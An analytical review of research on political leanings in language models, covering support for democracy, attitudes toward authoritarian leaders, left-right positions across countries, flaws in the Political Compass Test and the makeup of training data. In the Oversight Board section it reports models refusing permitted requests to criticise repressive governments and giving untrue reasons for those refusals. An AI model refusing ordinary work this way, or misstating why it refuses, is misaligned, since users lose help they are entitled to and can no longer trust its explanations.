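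Political figures made up 38.0 percent of the role models in English, and 35.9 percent of these political figures were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the shares were 45.3 and 42.0 percent. Authoritarian figures therefore made up about one in seven of all the role models in English and almost one in five in Mandarin. They included Fidel Castro, Bashar al-Assad and Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues see an implicit authoritarian leaning in these answers, but the figure of 35.9 percent is hard to interpret without a baseline. Uzbekistan has never had a freely elected president, so any Uzbek president a model names will be authoritarian. In countries under authoritarian rule, 67.2 percent of the political role models were authoritarian, far above the overall average. The judge's instructions were also strict. A member of a government counted as authoritarian if most adults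 in the country couldn't vote, which, taken literally, would include George Washington.

The models may also have taken "role model" to mean someone important. When the researchers repeated the task for 20 countries and defined a role model as a positive example, DeepSeek's authoritarian share fell from 33 to 19 percent in English and from 63 to 35 percent in Mandarin. When they asked for famous people instead, the shares rose to between 44 and 78 percent across the three models they tried. But the definition barely changed GPT-4o's answers in English and didn't improve Llama's in Mandarin. A model that lists Assad as a role model even after such a definition has given a bad answer, whatever the cause. The same model may still reject military rule whenever asked about it.

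### Near-perfect marks on Dahl's institutions

Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik tested whether models support democracy, as Dahl defined it, regardless of where they come from. The six models were ChatGPT from the United States, Le Chat from France, PLLuM from Poland, Jais from the United Arab Emirates, DeepSeek from China and GigaChat from Russia. Each model answered in the main language of its home country.

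The Pew Research Center's nine questions about the importance of democratic institutions are the part of the study closest to Dahl's list. Each question is worth up to 10 points, for a maximum of 90. Four models scored 90, and the other two, Jais and DeepSeek, scored 89. Even a model from Sberbank, a Russian state-controlled bank, gave 10 points each to uncensored media and free opposition parties.

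This is the strongest evidence that models from very different countries all support liberal-democratic institutions. Unlike people, the models made almost no distinction between the institutions. But because their scores are at the top of the scale, we can't tell whether one model supports these institutions more firmly than another. The questions have also been public for years, as Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik point out, so the models may have learned the expected answers too.

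The models differed on other scales, and the paper combines all of them in an index that puts PLLuM at 100 and Jais at 0. The index always assigns 0 to whichever model comes last, so Jais's score doesn't mean it has no democratic values. The index also measures views about government poorly. On the five questions about forms of rule, such as a strong leader without parliament or rule by the army, Jais tied with ChatGPT for the most democratic score, 14, while PLLuM scored 10. The models' order in the index instead matches their order on the Right-Wing Authoritarianism scale, which includes statements about sin, tradition and homosexuality.

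Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik conclude that the models' orientations resemble public opinion in their home countries. The resemblance is suggestive, but they tested only six models. They also didn't question Jais in Polish or PLLuM in Arabic, so the language of the questions may explain part of the resemblance.

DeepSeek's chatbot answered nine sensitive questions, but its website deleted the answers within a few seconds. Five of them were answers to questions about democratic institutions, out of nine asked on that topic. Someone using the site would have concluded that DeepSeek couldn't answer questions about press censorship. The researchers concluded that the website filtered the answers, not the model, whose recorded score was almost perfect.

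### Does a model take after its makers?

People are more likely to ask a chatbot who someone is than to ask it to rate army rule on a scale from 1 to 4. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) used the first kind of request, asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, from politicians and generals to activists and writers, in up to six languages. Each prompt simply requested a description of someone, such as Edward Snowden, with no hint that the test was about opinions. In a new conversation, the same model then read the description and rated how positively it portrayed the person.

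The researchers also tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for human rights or opposition to the European Union, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. Models from Western countries were more positive than the others about figures associated with freedom and human rights, equality, peace and minority groups, while the two models from Arab countries were less positive about them. Prompts in English, French and Spanish also brought more favorable descriptions of human rights advocates, and prompts in Chinese brought less favorable descriptions of China's critics.

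These results are relative, because Buyl and colleagues subtracted the average for each tag before comparing the groups. If every model had praised human rights advocates, some would still have scored below average. So the study can show that models differ, but not how far any of them is from a neutral position, and the researchers doubt that such a position exists.

The title also claims more about the cause than the data can support. A company's home country affects its model's languages and training text, as well as the laws the company must obey. YandexGPT, for instance, supports only Russian and English, so it may have been trained on proportionally more Russian text than Claude. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these influences. Models from the same country also differed from one another. American models varied in their assessments of progressive figures, and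 some Chinese models were more internationally oriented than others.

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) tested whether models favor the leaders of the countries where they were developed. In March 2025, they had GPT-4o, Grok, France's Mistral and China's DeepSeek rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on the economy, international relations, human rights and the environment. Mistral didn't rate Emmanuel Macron any higher than the other models did. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other models did, but it consistently rated Macron higher than Xi, and it put Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. In English, the countries and territories DeepSeek favored most were Taiwan and Japan.

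DeepSeek appears to have learned mostly from the same text as its Western competitors and then received some extra training or instructions about China. The reasoning it writes before its final answer supports the idea that it received this extra guidance. When asked about Xi, it wrote of a need to avoid "commentary on domestic policies", then declared support for his leadership in its final answer. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and China also rose when the questions were in Chinese, particularly in the simplified characters that mainland China uses. GPT-4o's ratings followed much the same pattern across languages, although it rated Xi much lower, so a Chinese developer's instructions can't be the only reason that ratings vary with language.

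All four models also rated Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin negatively, even though Trump won a free election. Ratings of leaders mix opinions of the political system with opinions of the person and the party, a weakness this audit shares with the 39-question score.

### Refusing to criticize repressive governments

The evidence above suggests a mild to strong preference for democracy. The main contrary evidence is in the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, and Meta pays for it through a trust. In March 2026 its staff tested ten models from six companies, including one from Meta.

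The study covered five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). It used four targets in each place: a high office, a named person, a governing institution or ruling party, and the government as a whole. Running seven English prompts five times each for every target produced 13,524 usable responses.

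| Type of request | Prompts | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism | A protest flyer; a satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Opinion (yes or no) | Has the target done a good job? Are there good reasons to join a protest against it? Should I support it? | 41% | 41% |
| Violence | An argument that violence is justified; a violent limerick | 94% | 92% |

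Only the requests for criticism showed a significant difference in refusals, which was large and varied widely between models. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer or limerick about anyone. Llama 4 Maverick refused none of the requests about permissive places and 30 percent of those about restrictive ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16 percent and 59 percent, respectively.

The models often gave untrue reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and once said it couldn't make one about him "or any other political leader", but it made all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. When Gemini 3 Pro declined to criticize the king of Thailand, it cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws, which punish insults to the monarchy. The request had come from Australia, where those laws don't apply.

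The models' opinions followed a different pattern. When the models gave a yes or no, they were significantly more likely to recommend supporting the authorities in permissive places than in restrictive ones. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join a protest in restrictive places. Their answers on whether the authorities had done a good job did not differ significantly between the two.

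### How both results can be true

Llama 4 Maverick did all of these things. Whenever it answered the question about support for an authority in a restrictive place, its answer was no, and it nearly always cited human rights. It also refused every request for a flyer against Xi and answered that there were no good reasons to protest against him.

These answers are compatible if the model associates China with punishing dissidents. That would be a reason not to support the government, and also a reason to think that a protester, or someone carrying a flyer, could end up in prison. Of the 232 responses that advised against protest in restrictive places, 133 (57 percent) mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 18 of 145 (12 percent) for permissive places, which fits this reading. The Oversight Board counts a "no" to the protest question as favorable to the government, even though a "no"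 that warns of arrest does not praise the government.

Concern for protesters' safety doesn't fully explain the answers of the two DeepSeek models, which always advised against protesting when the target was Chinese. Across all three opinion questions, one model favored China's authorities 100 percent of the time and the other 84 percent. The model with the 84 percent figure favored Turkey's authorities only 2 percent of the time, although Turkey also prosecutes people for insulting its president. Special treatment of China would explain that difference, which a general worry about protesters would not.

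The two results also come partly from different models. Most of the gap in support came from Llama and Grok, and most of the gap in advice about protest came from Llama and the DeepSeek models. A model that refuses to give opinions drops out of the opinion figures. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had one of the widest gaps in refusals and gave comparatively few opinions. An average over ten models can therefore combine refusals from one model with praise for democracy from another.

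Whether models overrepresent liberal-democratic values depends on whether one counts the values they state or the help they give. A model can rate a free press ten out of ten and still refuse to help somebody use that freedom. In the Oversight Board's tests, models were least likely to help with criticism of the governments that restrict speech the most. By this measure, they underrepresent a liberal-democratic value, at least in their conduct.

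### What might cause the refusals

The Oversight Board says the differences could come from associations in the training data, the later training that shapes a model's behavior, deliberate restrictions by companies, or a combination of these, but it doesn't claim to know which. It suspects that the weaker differences come from the training data and the more consistent ones from later training. Whether a model gives opinions at all looks like a company's design choice, since most models refused to give them about equally often for both groups of countries.

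The speech laws may not explain the difference in refusals. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, calls all five restrictive places "not free" and all five permissive ones "free", so a model might be reacting to the laws, to the danger of repression in general, or to how often news reports call a country's politics sensitive. Taiwan strongly protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests for criticism there, compared with 7.5 percent in the other four permissive places. Taiwanese law can't explain this, though the dispute with China could.

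Some refusals of the flyer prompt may also be reasonable caution about a user who seems to be in China. The Oversight Board worries that demonstrators in Brisbane might not get help with a flyer about China, but its prompt began by stating that there was a protest *in* the country concerned, and a flyer could put someone in China in danger. Most models refused the limerick prompt, which mentioned no protest, less often than the flyer prompt, and caution is a much weaker reason to refuse a limerick.

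### Headlines about Western leaders

Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026) is representative of how the press presented these findings. Its summary line says the leading chatbots are "far more willing" to criticize democratic leaders. The models did write more of the critical pieces requested about permissive places (86 percent), but they still wrote 66 percent of those about restrictive ones.

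Two of the group's five members are Japan and Taiwan, so "Western" is the wrong word for it. "Leaders" is too narrow, because the targets included parliaments, parties and whole governments. The tests used the underlying models directly rather than the consumer chatbots, with the cloud providers' extra content filters switched off.

The larger problem is the word "criticise", which suggests that the models think worse of Western leaders or attack them more unprompted. The models wrote the flyers and limericks on request, so these measure whether a model will comply. When the same models gave their own view on whom to support, they favored the permissive governments, which is probably the opposite of what a reader who saw only the headline would guess.

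## Left and right within democracies

All eight parties in Sweden's parliament, from the socialist Left Party to the nationalist Sweden Democrats, compete in free elections. A chatbot could agree with any of them and still support every institution on Dahl's list. Whether models lean left is therefore a separate question from whether they favor democracy. Six models earned near-perfect marks on Pew's questions about democratic institutions, but this does not show that they lean left.

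People often treat evidence that models lean left as evidence that they favor liberal democracy, partly because "liberal" can describe either and partly because of the questionnaires used. The best-known questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Models usually land in the left-libertarian quarter, and "libertarian" sounds like support for civil liberties and limits on power. But the test includes statements such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong", and someone who agrees with that may support elections and courts as much as someone who disagrees.

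### American questions

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* gave six models a set of political questions that researchers had designed. It sorted the answers by whether they contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The newspaper concluded that chatbots have "clear political leanings", in a passage that Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* quotes. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the figures:

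| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya, a model from the right-wing social media platform Gab, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, even though Gab advertises the model's conservative principles. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave left-leaning answers more often. Gemini presented both sides 93 percent of the time.

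The *Post* told the models to write no more than 30 words, which leaves little room to present a second side. The test therefore measures which argument a model puts first when space is short, and it probably exaggerates how one-sided the same models are in ordinary conversation. It can also miss a political lean, because a model that lists arguments for both sides and then always recommends the left-wing policy would count as balanced.

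Some of the questions also mix left-right position with support for liberal-democratic values. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory. Only Gemini gave an argument in favor, which was that expansion could strengthen the economy. Rejecting conquest presumably raised the other five models' left-leaning totals, although plenty of conservatives reject it too. The Decoder objects that on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with human rights or scientific consensus. Training on facts might even be enough to move a model left, a possibility that researchers have tested, according to Communications of the ACM.

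Other answers do look left-leaning, at least in America. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single-payer healthcare system, and both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have favored for decades. The same answers would place a model differently in Europe, where the European Union doesn't admit countries with the death penalty and many conservatives defend tax-funded healthcare.

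### Swedish writing tasks

Before Sweden's September 2026 election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six models on writing tasks that voters might ask for. They combined 97 policy proposals from three voting advice applications, plus ten statements of their own, with 77 tasks, such as writing a speech, a policy brief or a LinkedIn post. They worded each request in neutral, favorable and unfavorable versions, which produced about 148,000 Swedish texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text on a five-step scale from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it).

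For the neutral requests, the researchers averaged these scores into a position on each issue and measured its distance from each party's position. The parties' positions were −2, −1, +1 or +2, because the voting advice applications offer no middle answer. The table shows the average distances for four of the eight parties, ordered from left to right.

| Model | Left Party | Social Democrats | Moderates | Sweden Democrats |
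|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.60 | 1.72 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.72 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.73 | 1.49 | 1.58 | 1.71 |
| Mistral Large | 1.71 | 1.45 | 1.59 | 1.74 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 1.78 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.68 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.92 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.57 |

Sweden's center-left Social Democrats were the closest party to all six models, though Grok was almost as close to the center-right Moderates. No model was significantly closer to one party than to another. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma says the models "often end up somewhere towards the middle of the Swedish political landscape".

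This conclusion is weaker than it sounds, for two reasons. First, a model that wrote perfectly balanced text would score 0 on every issue. Its distance from a party would be 2 wherever the party completely agrees or disagrees, and 1 wherever the party gives a milder answer. The average distance would then depend only on how emphatic the party is, not on which side it takes. GPT came close to this case, since most of its texts were neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances may reflect the parties' answering styles more than GPT's own positions.

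Second, the models tended to support whatever proposal they were given. When the request was neutral, no model wrote mostly opposing texts on any issue. Excluding Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender (a progressive proposal), +0.79 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act (a conservative one), and +0.63 on immediately deporting foreigners for minor offenses. The published example of a neutral request asks for an essay on *why* Sweden should adopt the euro, so it isn't surprising that models argued in favor. A model that supports left-wing and right-wing proposals alike will score near the middle without favoring centrist positions.

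Comparisons between models avoid both problems, because every model received the same requests. Grok scored +1.22 on making health and education staff report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. Grok also scored −0.46 on a third legal gender and +1.92 on repealing the Gender Recognition Act. A model that simply went along with requests would have supported both proposals, but Grok leaned conservative on each.

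None of the study's 107 issues is about whether elections should be free, courts independent or newspapers uncensored, even though one of its eight policy areas has "democracy" in its name. The closest issue is a proposal to scale back public service broadcasting. The study therefore has almost no bearing on liberal-democratic values.

### Country, task and model version

The American and Swedish results seem to conflict, but three differences between the tests could account for that.

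Most obviously, the political center differs between countries. Bruinsma and colleagues report that an American study with similar writing tasks found all its models closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. A model with fixed views on taxes and welfare could well lean left in the United States and sit near the center in Sweden, where the whole spectrum is further left on those issues. The number of parties also matters. With only two, a model is always closer to one of them unless it is exactly halfway between, whereas with eight it can be closest to a party in the middle.

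Differences between model versions explain less of the contrast between the *Post*'s results and the Swedish researchers'. Both tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek gave one-sided left-leaning answers to 70 percent of the *Post*'s questions, but in Swedish its profile closely resembled those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral. The two tested different versions of the other companies' models, so changes to those models could account for some of the contrast in their results.

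The results probably depend heavily on the task. OpenAI's model was the most one-sided in the *Post*'s test and the most neutral in the Swedish one. The tests used different versions of the model, but a full policy brief also leaves much more room for balance than a 30-word answer.

A Swiss study better isolates the effect of the task, because it varies the kind of question within one country. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss candidates answer before elections, and compared their replies with those of 184 members of parliament. He also gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked them to vote yes or no on each. Eight answered often enough to be included in the comparison.

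On the questionnaire, the models agreed less with parties further to the right, with an average correlation of −0.77 between a party's position and the level of agreement. On the referendums, the correlation was +0.34, and most models agreed most with centrist or center-right parties. The models agreed with the left-wing Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

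Barmettler takes this as a sign that a political lean on abstract questions may not carry over to real decisions. Another explanation is that the models had learned the results in training, since the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026 and each prompt gave the title and date. GPT-5.4 sided with the voters on 47 of the 48, including 92 percent of the close ones, which would be hard to do through political judgment alone. A model that repeats known results will look centrist if centrist parties usually back the winning side. Testing models on future referendums would avoid this problem.

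But memory can't explain all the results. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 referendums and Mistral on 40, and whether the proposal was progressive or conservative made little difference. In Sweden, when asked to write about 50 issues, a slightly newer Grok wrote only in support of the proposal in most of its answers. Rejecting most proposals when voting and supporting most when writing are not positions on the left-right axis.

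### Recommending a party

A model's own answers also poorly predict the advice it gives voters. Researchers in Denmark tested models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba in February and March 2026, using statements from a Danish candidate test. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), all the chatbots were at the center or to its left, close to the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative.

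The researchers then invented voters based on real candidates' answers and asked the chatbots to recommend a party to each. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some chatbots never made the Conservatives, the center-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats their first choice. These three parties are all right of center, so a left lean may have contributed. But a left lean would not explain why the chatbots favored Liberal Alliance, which is further right on economics than Venstre.

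In Germany, the skew went the other way. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, found that a model recommended the far-right AfD about 1.5 times as often as a standard formula that matches voters with parties on the issues they care about. It hardly ever recommended Die Linke, a left-wing party. Even so, following the model's advice would have led most people to a party closer to their views, especially those with little interest in politics or little formal education. Perhaps models associate some parties with a few vivid positions and overlook the rest, but neither study establishes the cause.

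### Role-play and the missing zero

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) also avoids bare opinion questions, by placing models in 20 role-play scenarios on subjects such as a union drive at work or a city that shelters undocumented migrants. Each scenario has four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three models, including Claude, which was also being tested, rated how strongly each response showed ten traits, five classed as liberal and five as conservative. The ratings combine into a score from −100 (right) to +100 (left).

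Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39, and Grok scored −8, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The role-play produced firmer answers than direct questions did, but barely changed which side the answers favored.

However, the neutral point on this scale is above zero. When Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a deliberately balanced answer, it scored 15.5 on average, while a plainly left-leaning answer scored 50.1 and a plainly right-leaning one scored −62.3. Measured from the balanced answer, Claude, at 24.8, is only about a quarter of the way to the left-leaning answer, while Llama, at 38.6, is two-thirds of the way. Grok is now clearly on the right, about three-tenths of the way to the right-leaning answer. These reference points are rough because there is only one example of each kind, but the other seven models remain to the left of the balanced answer.

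The traits also blur the distinction between left-wing and liberal-democratic attitudes again. Deference to authority counts as a conservative trait, and the models showed less of it than of any other trait. But a conservative who distrusts government power would also score low on it.

### What goes wrong with the Political Compass Test

Before these newer designs, most evidence came from questionnaires, which researchers still use widely. In a 2024 study, David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave eleven political tests to 24 chatbots. Scimex's *Who would AI vote for?* reports that most results were left of center. Rozado could also move a chatbot left, right or to the center by training it further on selected political texts. He cautioned that the results did not show that companies had built in the lean on purpose.

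The Political Compass Test is the most popular of these instruments. Respondents rate 62 statements on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the test converts their answers into two scores between −10 and +10.

Tests that force a chatbot to choose from fixed options describe it poorly if it would normally decline to answer. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gave an early warning about this in 2023, when they checked a study that reported that ChatGPT favored the left. The study had used such a test on an older model that didn't power ChatGPT. When they asked GPT-4 for its opinion, it declined to give one in 84 percent of cases, according to TechSpot.

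Refusals still make it hard to compare models' political positions. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of Barmettler's referendum questions in German when he supplied only the short summary, so he left it out of the comparison. Researchers who include such a model must assign a value to its missing answers, and using the midpoint makes it look centrist.

Prompt wording also affects models' answers. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 finding by Paul Röttger and colleagues that models change their answers when a prompt forces them to pick an option, and again when someone lightly rewords the prompt or lets them answer freely. Kamal and colleagues tested four small models with ten prompts and found that the prompt significantly affected every model's economic score.

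Kamal and colleagues then trained the models further on eight datasets, four with political text and four without. The nonpolitical text shifted the scores about as often as the political text. Reading summaries of scientific papers wouldn't change a person's politics, so the researchers doubt that the test measures anything like a political view in a model. A milder interpretation is that any further training can weaken tendencies learned in post-training, including political ones.

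The most thorough examination of the test is *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026). The test's scoring formula is secret, so the researchers submitted 372 random sets of answers to its website and worked out the formula from the scores. They found that 18 statements affect the economic score, 43 affect the social score, and one affects neither. On average, changing an economic answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic score by 1.11 points, while the same change to a social answer moves the social score by 0.47.

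The formula makes the order of the options important. Among the social statements, agreement counts toward one side in 31 cases and toward the other in only 12, so giving the same answer every time doesn't produce a neutral social score. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", regardless of the statement, would get an economic score of zero and a social score of +4.36, which is well into the authoritarian range.

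Reversing the order of the options and their labels and averaging the results removes this error. But a model that always picks the option in the same position then ends up at (0, 0), the supposed political center, as does one that guesses at random. The smallest model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, landed near there, but half of its answers pointed each way, as they would by chance, so its position does not show that it is centrist.

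Even when a model responds to the statements, the test's center is arbitrary. Its makers have hardly changed the statements since 2001, and (0, 0) is not the average position of any country's voters. The test has no reference distribution, so it can show that one model is to the left of another but not that either is to the left of the public.

### Which findings hold up

The general lean to the left nevertheless holds up well. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models in 14 languages, with 300 combinations of wording, language, option order and other details for each model. Changing the language alone typically moved the scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Yet in the two largest models, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B, 67 to 71 percent of answers on each axis pointed in the left-libertarian direction, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Option order can't produce this pattern in their design,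 so the models must be responding to what the statements mean.

Studies that don't use multiple-choice answers find a similar result. In 2025, Rozado compared models' language with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress, and examined the models' policy recommendations and tone toward politicians. Barmettler counts this work among the studies that find a leftward lean. Khetan and Khetan cite a survey in which more than 10,000 Americans perceived nearly all of 24 models as left-leaning.

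Grok was also to the right of its competitors in the Swedish texts, the role-play and the *Post*'s test, though only some tests place it right of *center*. Brookings gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

Exact coordinates and party labels are unreliable. A difference of half a point on the Political Compass could come from the language of the questions, and "closest to the Social Democrats" could come from how mildly that party answers. Claims that models would vote or advise others in line with their questionnaire answers also look weak because of the results from Switzerland and Germany.

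A single coordinate also doesn't show how wide a range of political views a model will express when asked. In *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) had 27 models write essays on the test's 62 statements, first without a role and then in eight political roles, such as an authoritarian or a left-wing authoritarian. They had another model rate the essays, then calculated how much of the political map each model's essays covered. Without a role, 15 models were economically left, 12 were near the center and none was on the right.

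GPT-5 mini started far to the left, at −6.2, but covered 62.5 percent of the map when given roles. DeepSeek-R1 started near the center and covered only 1.3 percent. A right-wing user who wants help with a speech might well be better off with GPT-5 mini, even though DeepSeek-R1 would rank as more neutral in any ranking by coordinates.

In Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study, most models could not or would not write from authoritarian positions, whether left-wing or right-wing. Debevc and colleagues found something similar when they told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians. Excluding the smallest model, 74 percent of the economic answers were left-wing, as instructed, but only 48 percent of the social answers were authoritarian, which is no better than chance. This is some evidence that left-wing economics and authoritarianism are separate in the models as well as in theory, though the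 test's social axis is too broad to show that the models were resisting threats to elections or courts. Models in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's study also had trouble with the free-market libertarian role, so the difficulty was not limited to authoritarian positions.

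## What internet text contributes

Ceron and colleagues found only a correlation between models' political answers and their training text. Other researchers have tested the link directly by changing the text, but what their results mean for real models depends on whose text those models learn from.

### Who writes the open web

Most large training collections start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages maintained by an American nonprofit of the same name. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages. English usually accounts for nearly half of a month's crawl. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026) compares each language's share of the pages with its share of the world's speakers.

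| Language | Share of pages | Share of speakers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 18.5% | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5% | 3.1% | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7% | 1.6% | 3.6 |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 14.3% | 0.4 |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 1.5% | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 6.8% | 0.6 |
| French | 4.4% | 3.8% | 1.2 |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 4.1% | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but Japanese and German have the most per speaker. This fits Qi and colleagues' finding that models' answers resemble those of people in rich countries, not just Western ones. Russian doesn't fit either pattern very well.

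Common Crawl also seems to overrepresent English relative to the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory that studies linguistic diversity online, estimates in *www state of multilingualism* that about 20 percent of all web pages are in English and 19 percent in Chinese. If that is right, much of the tilt toward English comes from which pages the crawler collects, not from who writes online. Developers seem to add to the tilt. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) had each of several downloadable models generate 100,000 pieces of text and used the mix of languages in that text to estimate the mix in the training data. The generated text leaned strongly toward English compared with Common Crawl, although later training in English could also contribute to this.

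Web addresses give a rough idea of where the pages come from. In Common Crawl's figures for early 2026, European country endings such as .de and .fr account for 29.7 percent of pages, Asian ones for 8.9 percent, South American ones for 3.0 percent and African ones for 0.6 percent. Another 45 percent of pages have .com or .net addresses, which sites in any country can use. Differences in how often sites choose these addresses over country endings are unlikely to explain the almost fiftyfold gap between Europe and Africa.

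Most of these pages have nothing to do with politics. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages and ranked websites by how many other well-linked sites link to them. The least-linked 99 percent of sites held about 70 percent of the pages. These sites included a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and a German hair salon. Universities, national news outlets and government bodies were mostly in the middle ranks, which held 27 percent of the pages. Small businesses rarely write about politics, so institutions probably wrote a much larger share of the political text than of the text overall.

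A small minority of users writes most social media posts. Pew Research Center found in 2019 that among American adults on Twitter, the most active tenth wrote 80 percent of the tweets. But Common Crawl doesn't include pages that require a login, so it omits a lot of social media. The most prolific posters can influence models only through open forums, pages that quote them, and data that developers get in other ways.

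Language models also write a growing share of internet text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 24 percent of crawlable pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022. This could compound sharpening. If a model favors a free press in 95 percent of its replies, the text it adds to the web will be more one-sided than the text it learned from, and the next model will learn from that. The effect on political answers is probably small so far, because AI text is most common on the least-linked sites, which contain little political text.

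### What paywalls and crawler blocks remove

Many news publishers now opt out of web crawling. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures one consequence in FineWeb, a filtered version of Common Crawl that developers use for training. The paper counts pages from state media, a category that includes both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and government mouthpieces such as Russia's RT. Of the English pages in this category, the share from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025.

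This sounds as if propaganda has flooded the training data, but state media of all kinds made up only 0.36 percent of English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. Multiplying the figures shows what changed:

| Outlets | Share of all English pages, 2013 | Share of all English pages, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government-controlled | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Independent | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Controlled outlets' share of the crawl hardly grew, while the independent broadcasters almost disappeared from it. Most of the broadcasters' decline came in 2024, and Li and colleagues attribute it to publishers opting out of crawling.

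The "controlled" label also includes outlets that aren't authoritarian. The researchers applied 2025 ratings to every year, and under those ratings Voice of America and Radio Free Europe, which the US government funds, count as controlled. With 2022 ratings, the controlled share instead rises from 33 to 82 percent.

Private newspapers are also restricting access to their articles. The hawkish Washington think tank FDD (2026) reports that most major legacy news sites block AI companies' crawlers, and that prominent Western outlets charge for articles while state media publish theirs for free. If this continues and developers don't pay for access, future models will learn from less of the journalism that is said to make models overrepresent liberal-democratic values.

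State media supply a much larger share of pages in small languages. In the multilingual version of FineWeb, Li and colleagues traced 17.8 percent of Uyghur pages, 8.3 percent of Turkmen pages and 7.8 percent of Belarusian pages to state media, compared with only 1.0 percent for Russian and 0.2 percent for Chinese. A high share doesn't necessarily indicate propaganda, though. State media supplied 7.7 percent of pages in Nynorsk, one of Norway's two written standards, and 6.8 percent in Māori, and all of the outlets in both languages were independent.

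Counting outlets does not measure how censorship affects what everyone else writes. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, notes that Russian law restricts what people can publish about subjects such as LGBT rights. Russian web text about them therefore overstates agreement with the government, even on private websites, so the model's developers filtered Russian text by topic as well as by source. According to *Apertus* (2025), Russian is the largest language in the non-English part of the FineWeb collection, with 13.3 percent of documents, and Mandarin is second with 12.7 percent. About a quarter of these documents are thus in languages whose largest countries censor political writing heavily, although both languages have many writers beyond the reach of the Russian and Chinese governments.

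### Training models further on partisan text

In 2023, Shangbin Feng and colleagues continued pretraining existing language models on left-leaning or right-leaning news and forum posts, then compared each model's Political Compass scores before and after. The test's arbitrary center doesn't matter much here, because each model is compared with itself. The models tended to move toward the politics of the text, although most of the shifts were small. Li and colleagues note that the biases also carried over into practical tasks such as detecting hate speech and misinformation.

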